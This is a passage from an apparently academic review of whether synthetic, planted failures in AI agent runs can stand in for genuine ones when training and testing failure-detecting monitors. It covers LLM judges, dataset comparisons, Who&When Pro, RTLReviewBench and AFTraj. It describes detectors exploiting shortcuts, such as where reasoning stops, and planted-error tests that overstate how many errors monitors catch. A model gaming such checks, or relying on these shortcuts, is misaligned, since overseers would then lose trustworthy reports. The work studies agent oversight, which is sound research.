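They take this as evidence that AEGIS differs from genuine failures no more than two sets of genuine failures differ from each other. Comparing two genuine collections is a good idea because it gives the other distances a baseline. But a classifier might easily tell Who&When from MAST's data, since different systems produced them. If so, AEGIS could be just as easy to recognize. Averages also don't show how the items vary. A thousand copies of a trajectory at the center of Who&When would have almost the same centroid as Who&When itself.

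A classifier trained on the same embeddings would have tested the claim directly, but the paper doesn't report one. It should be trained to tell AEGIS from each genuine collection, and the genuine collections from each other as a baseline. If it couldn't tell AEGIS apart, the embeddings might still have lost details that distinguish it. Kong and colleagues don't explain how they fitted whole trajectories into a model designed for sentences. They also found that detectors began to overfit the "specific stylistic patterns" of their synthetic data after two rounds of training, so the data does seem to have a recognizable style.

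### Language models as judges of transcripts

Researchers now often ask a language model to tell synthetic transcripts from real ones without training it for the task. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents find the right tool, adds synthetic trajectories to real ones from retail and telecom tasks. Each synthetic trajectory first had to pass checks, including that its calls were valid and that it was not a clone. A judge then compared pairs of real and synthetic trajectories and picked the synthetic one as human-authored in 57.0% of the retail pairs and 68.9% of the telecom pairs.

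If synthetic and real trajectories came from the same distribution, both rates (68.9% and 57.0%) should be close to 50%. Guessing would be an unlikely explanation for 68.9% with about 30 pairs, and for 57.0% with about 200. The telecom trajectories therefore probably passed every individual check but still differed from real ones in some general way.

The choice of judge matters a lot. *OSynth*, the collection of synthetic meetings, used one model to revise each transcript until another could no longer tell it from a real meeting. When a single Claude model filled both roles, it usually declared the transcript indistinguishable in the first round, even though obvious signs of generation remained, such as tidy recaps and perfect turn-taking. A Gemini judge kept finding these signs and accepted transcripts only after several rounds.

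Once researchers have revised their data to satisfy a judge, that judge's approval is no longer good evidence. Lopez-Paz and Oquab say much the same of image generators trained against a classifier, and recommend training a fresh classifier on new data. For *OSynth*, the independent check came from people, who picked out the synthetic excerpt in 56.3% of 378 pairs, compared with 79.6% of 54 pairs for a cruder version. The paper acknowledges that 56.3% is above chance.

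The mix of transcripts can also mislead judges. When Lim and Neo compared simulated coding sessions with 30 real ones, they made sure ten of the real sessions contained misbehavior. Otherwise, a judge could have identified the simulations just by noticing misbehavior.

### Comparing datasets feature by feature

Researchers can also compare datasets directly, without a judge. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of measures for synthetic agent trajectories. One is the total variation distance between the datasets' shares of calls to each tool. Another compares the number of calls per trajectory, and a third compares which tool agents use next, given the ones they have just used.

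These measures can disagree. In both genuine and synthetic runs of the aquarium task, half the calls might go to the search tool and half to the page reader. But when a page fails to load, the agent might try it again in the genuine runs and go back to searching in the synthetic ones. Only the third measure would detect this difference. Wang and colleagues found that no single measure was enough when they tested them on deliberately degraded versions of three benchmarks. For instance, they masked up to 90% of the words in the instructions and had a model fill them in.

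For failures, researchers could compare the types of error, their positions and the agents responsible in the same way. But they need labels for the genuine failures, and such labels are scarce. If 20% of the 184 failures in Who&When had a particular type of error, the 95% interval would be about 14% to 26%. A generator that split its errors evenly among 14 types would plant this type about 7% of the time, which is far enough below the interval to question the generator. A rate of 16% would be within the interval, so this sample would be too small to question a generator with that rate.

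## Whether synthetic failures do the work of genuine ones

The argument for synthetic failures assumes that they can replace genuine ones for training and testing detectors. People's inability to tell the two apart doesn't prove this, because a detector may pick up on differences that people miss. Synthetic failures can also be useful without fooling anyone. Pilots practice in simulators that nobody would mistake for an airplane, and a detector might likewise learn from obviously artificial failures.

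The requirements for synthetic failures depend on how researchers use them. For training a detector, what it learns from them must also work on genuine failures. For choosing between detectors, the scores must rank them correctly, even if all the scores are too high. For predicting how many errors a detector will miss in practice, the scores themselves must be accurate.

### Training on planted errors

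Even exact copies of genuine errors can be poor training material. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to notice mistakes in their own working on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They planted errors in correct solutions and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. To make the errors realistic, they studied the mistakes models made without this training and wrote a program to imitate them.

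The planted errors were very close to the genuine ones. For each multiplication solution in which the models had made a genuine error, 10,000 planted errors were sampled at the same point. More than 95% of the genuine errors appeared among the planted ones, token for token. No labeler could tell a genuine error from an identical planted one, but the trained models still missed many genuine errors.

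| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Genuine errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to context. Their program planted errors at random points, whereas a model's own errors occur where something about the problem misleads it. Whatever misled the model may also keep it from detecting the error afterwards. Detectors that read other agents' logs might not be misled in the same way, so the drop could be smaller for them.

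A detector can also learn to find planted errors without learning what makes them errors. Who&When Pro, the large successor to Who&When, consists of 12,326 failures made by injecting one error into a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's developers kept only the runs in which the injected error turned success into failure, so there is good reason to trust the labels.

But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a shortcut to those labels. Who&When Pro's developers planted errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. In 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore finds the planted error in 310 of them.

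Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these runs. Both found at least 99.7% of the errors, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which was not fine-tuned. The researchers then filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points and the larger one's by 31 to 36, depending on the training run. GPT-4.1's fell by only about four. The fine-tuned models had been relying on where the reasoning stopped to locate the errors.

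Fixing that flaw wouldn't remove every trace. A simple classifier based on the words in each individual step found the planted error in all 311 runs. It also found 95% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another agent, whose reasoning usually continued to the end. In the text-game runs, its strongest clues included common words such as "already", "so" and "now", which few human labelers would think to check.

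### How much of the AEGIS gain carried over

Kong and colleagues got more encouraging results with AEGIS. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on their synthetic failures raised its average score from 13.99 to 26.51. The average combines six F1 scores on AEGIS's own test set with six on Who&When. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the true errors and produces few false positives.

Averaging the scores on each test set separately shows how much of the improvement carried over to genuine failures. The table also includes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of having the model imitate sample answers.

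| Model and training | AEGIS test set | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, sample answers | 13.7 → 34.4 | 14.3 → 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewards | 13.7 → 19.1 | 14.3 → 17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, sample answers | 10.8 → 26.6 | 9.5 → 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning, rewards | 13.6 → 14.6 | 12.6 → 20.5 |

The model in the top row gained 20.7 points on synthetic failures and 4.3 on genuine ones, so about five sixths of its overall improvement came from AEGIS's own test set. Its combined average is well above the 20.24 of OpenAI's o3, the best model without this training, but o3 scores higher on Who&When alone, at 21.8 to 18.6.

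The 4.3 points are also less useful than they look. The main score for naming the responsible agent rose only from 49.9 to 51.1. The score for naming the type of error rose from 1.6 to 9.9, but random guessing scores 8.7. The labels may partly explain these low error-type scores, because Kong and colleagues had a language model convert Who&When's written explanations into their 14 error types.

With more training, the model kept improving on the AEGIS test set, but its performance on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data. Kong and colleagues attribute this peak to the synthetic style. The model may also have learned other behaviors that don't carry over, such as naming several errors per run when Who&When records only one.

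Kong and colleagues needed genuine failures to know when to stop. They used Who&When for this, which probably makes their reported scores on it slightly too high.

The bottom row is the best evidence that the training carried over, because the model there improved far more on Who&When than on synthetic failures. Perhaps it had less chance to absorb a style because it wasn't imitating sample answers. But before training, it often ran out of space while reasoning and never finished its answer, so some of the improvement may come from learning to be brief.

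### When artificial data are good enough

A detector can learn to spot failures without training on any. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes one trained on 100 successful runs, which flags steps that depart from the patterns in those runs. Its F1 scores were higher than those of prompted language models, by 20% on familiar kinds of data and 7% on unfamiliar ones. Its training data is easy to tell from genuine failures by checking whether the task succeeded.

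Synthetic failures can also be useful without matching thousands of genuine ones, because few researchers have that many. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on one part of Who&When and tested it on the other. Its accuracy at finding the exact step of the error stayed at 3.5% on the 58 Magentic-One runs and fell from 19.1% to 18.9% on the other 126. Synthetic failures that raised accuracy by even a few percentage points would improve on training with so few genuine ones.

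Researchers can also combine synthetic and genuine failures. *AgenTracer* (2025) planted faults in successful runs and corrected steps in genuine failed runs to find which correction led to success. It then trained a detector on the combined set of more than 2,000 errors.

Training on genuine failures alone can also work, if researchers collect enough of them. In *CUA-RECOVERY*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 8,577 training examples in which a desktop computer agent recovers from a genuine error. Training on these examples raised the share of errors inherited from earlier steps that their model detected from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised it only to 23.6%.

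The study didn't train a model on planted errors, so we can't tell how much it mattered that the training errors were genuine. A direct comparison would be to train one copy of a detector on genuine failures and another on an equal number of synthetic failures from the same tasks and agents, then test both on other genuine failures.

### Estimating how many errors a detector will miss

Planted errors can make detectors look safer than they are. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on code that describes digital circuits. Each of the 42 circuit designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug and a version with a planted one. The real bugs came from AI models' failed attempts to write the code. The planted bugs were small edits to the correct version, such as swapping one operator for another.

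A simulator confirmed that the correct versions worked and the buggy ones didn't. Reviewers saw the specification with one version at a time and judged whether the code was correct. Both kinds of bug came from the same 42 designs, so a difference in how often reviewers missed each kind can't be due to one set having harder circuits.

| | Real bugs | Planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
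| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs as synthetic ones. False alarms barely changed, as expected, because the correct code was the same in both comparisons.

One weak model, Llama 3.3, accounts for nine of the 28 misses and four of the nine. Without it, the counts are 19 and five, so the pattern remains. Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 504 judgments as independent. All twelve reviewers saw the same 42 designs, so a few difficult bugs could account for many of the misses.

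These planted bugs, called single-operator mutants, are also about the simplest kind of synthetic error. Each is a small change in one place, whereas a model that writes a real bug is trying to write correct code, and all of the code it writes may look reasonable. A generator that plans its errors, like the one for CORRECT-Error, might produce bugs that are harder to catch. Synthetic errors can even be harder to fix than real ones, as SWE-at-Scale's bugs were for the AI system that tried to fix them.

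Real bugs need checking too. In Mahmud's original, larger set of 120 designs, half of the 118 misses involved six "bugs" where the code failed its tests only because of how the simulator handled timing and starting values, not because of logic errors.

### CORRECT-Error scores next to Who&When scores

Yu and colleagues tested detectors on CORRECT-Error and Who&When, but did not match the runs between the two. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B, without extra help, located the decisive error to within one step.

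| Failures | Within one step |
|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 runs by teams an algorithm assembled | 42.9% |
| Who&When, 58 runs by Magentic-One | 8.6% |
| CORRECT-Error, GPT-4o-mini subset | 34.1% on average (10.2% to 64.0% across seven task sets) |
| CORRECT-Error, GPT-5-nano subset | 29.2% on average (6.4% to 62.8%) |

The score for Who&When as a whole is 32%, so the synthetic failures look about as difficult as the genuine ones, though the match could easily be a coincidence. Both parts of Who&When contain genuine failures, yet their scores differ by a factor of five, partly because of the length of the runs. A random guess lands within one step of the error up to 30% of the time in a ten-step run, but only about 3% in a 100-step run. The tasks also range from exam questions to web research.

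The genuine Magentic-One runs compare more closely with CORRECT-Error's synthetic runs on GAIA's general tasks, because both come from versions of Magentic-One. The detector located the error to within one step in 28.6% and 16.7% of runs in the two GAIA sets, compared with 8.6% of the genuine runs, so the synthetic errors may be easier to find. However, these percentages fit counts of only 4 out of 14, 6 out of 36 and 5 out of 58. The combined GAIA rate is 20%, and a gap that large between the synthetic and genuine rates would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

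The effect of Yu and colleagues' own method differs more between genuine and synthetic failures. Giving Qwen2.5-7B their guides to known errors raised its accuracy within one step by 3.9 and 6.9 points on the two parts of Who&When, but by about 20 and 17 points on the synthetic benchmark, CORRECT-Error. Anyone relying on CORRECT-Error would therefore greatly overestimate how much the method helps with genuine failures. The gap may arise because similar guides were used to create the synthetic errors.

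The CORRECT-Error results may also contain a mistake. For three of the seven task sets, the method's scores are identical in both subsets at all three levels of tolerance, even though the scores without the method differ. Someone may have copied these nine figures from one subset to the other.

### Correcting for the mix of errors

A detector's overall score also depends on which errors the test contains. Hu and colleagues classified 619 genuine failures by six computer-using agents. Most were errors in planning or perception, and the typical error became visible only 17 steps after it was made. They found that execution errors, such as clicking the wrong thing, made up 19.1% of the genuine failures, and they estimate that the share is 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports similar mismatches from an analysis of twelve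 agents.

A hypothetical detector that catches 90% of execution errors and 40% of all others would catch 76% of the errors in GUI-Reflection's mix (0.712 × 90% + 0.288 × 40%) and 50% of those in the genuine mix (0.191 × 90% + 0.809 × 40%).

Researchers who know the genuine mix of error types can correct the score this way, but the correction assumes that synthetic errors are as easy to catch as genuine errors of the same type. RTLReviewBench gives reason to doubt that assumption. Testing the detector on even 100 genuine failures would estimate its score to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish 76% from 50%.

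To learn the genuine mix in the first place, researchers have to count genuine failures.

### Choosing between detectors

Synthetic errors can produce the right ranking even if the scores are wrong. On the 42 circuit designs, ranking the twelve reviewers by accuracy gives nearly the same order with planted bugs as with real ones (the rank correlation is about 0.95, where 1 means the same order). But accuracy includes false alarms on the correct versions, which were the same in both cases and accounted for most of the mistakes. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that planted bugs can identify the reviewer that misses the fewest real ones.

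Detectors ranked differently on injected failures than on natural ones in AFTraj, a benchmark that Xu and Gao examined. The detectors follow a run as it unfolds and must raise their first alarm at the step where it goes wrong. The test set has 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones.

| Detector | All | Natural | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activity | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
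| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, although GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures. The classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's activity comes first only because 66% of the failures are injected. If that share fell below 63%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would lead.

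The two classifiers score about 46 points lower on natural failures than on injected ones, but task type may explain part of that gap, because every coding failure in the test set is injected and most failures on general agent tasks are natural. On the general tasks alone, the gap is between 8 and 13 points, which could be chance. Either way, the combined score would mislead someone choosing a detector for natural failures.

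*RecordRoute* (2026) sensibly uses Who&When Pro's injected failures to study the parts of a detector, and natural failures to test how well the detector locates errors. Injected failures are convenient for studying the parts because researchers can produce many of them under controlled conditions.

Comparing two finished detectors on genuine failures takes more data than many researchers have. Suppose only the first detector is right on 20% of failures, only the second is right on 10%, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. Researchers would need about 230 genuine failures for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, more than the 184 in Who&When. They could use synthetic failures to rule out clearly weak detectors and save the genuine failures for comparing the last few candidates. They would first need to check that the synthetic test doesn't eliminate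 detectors that do well on genuine failures.
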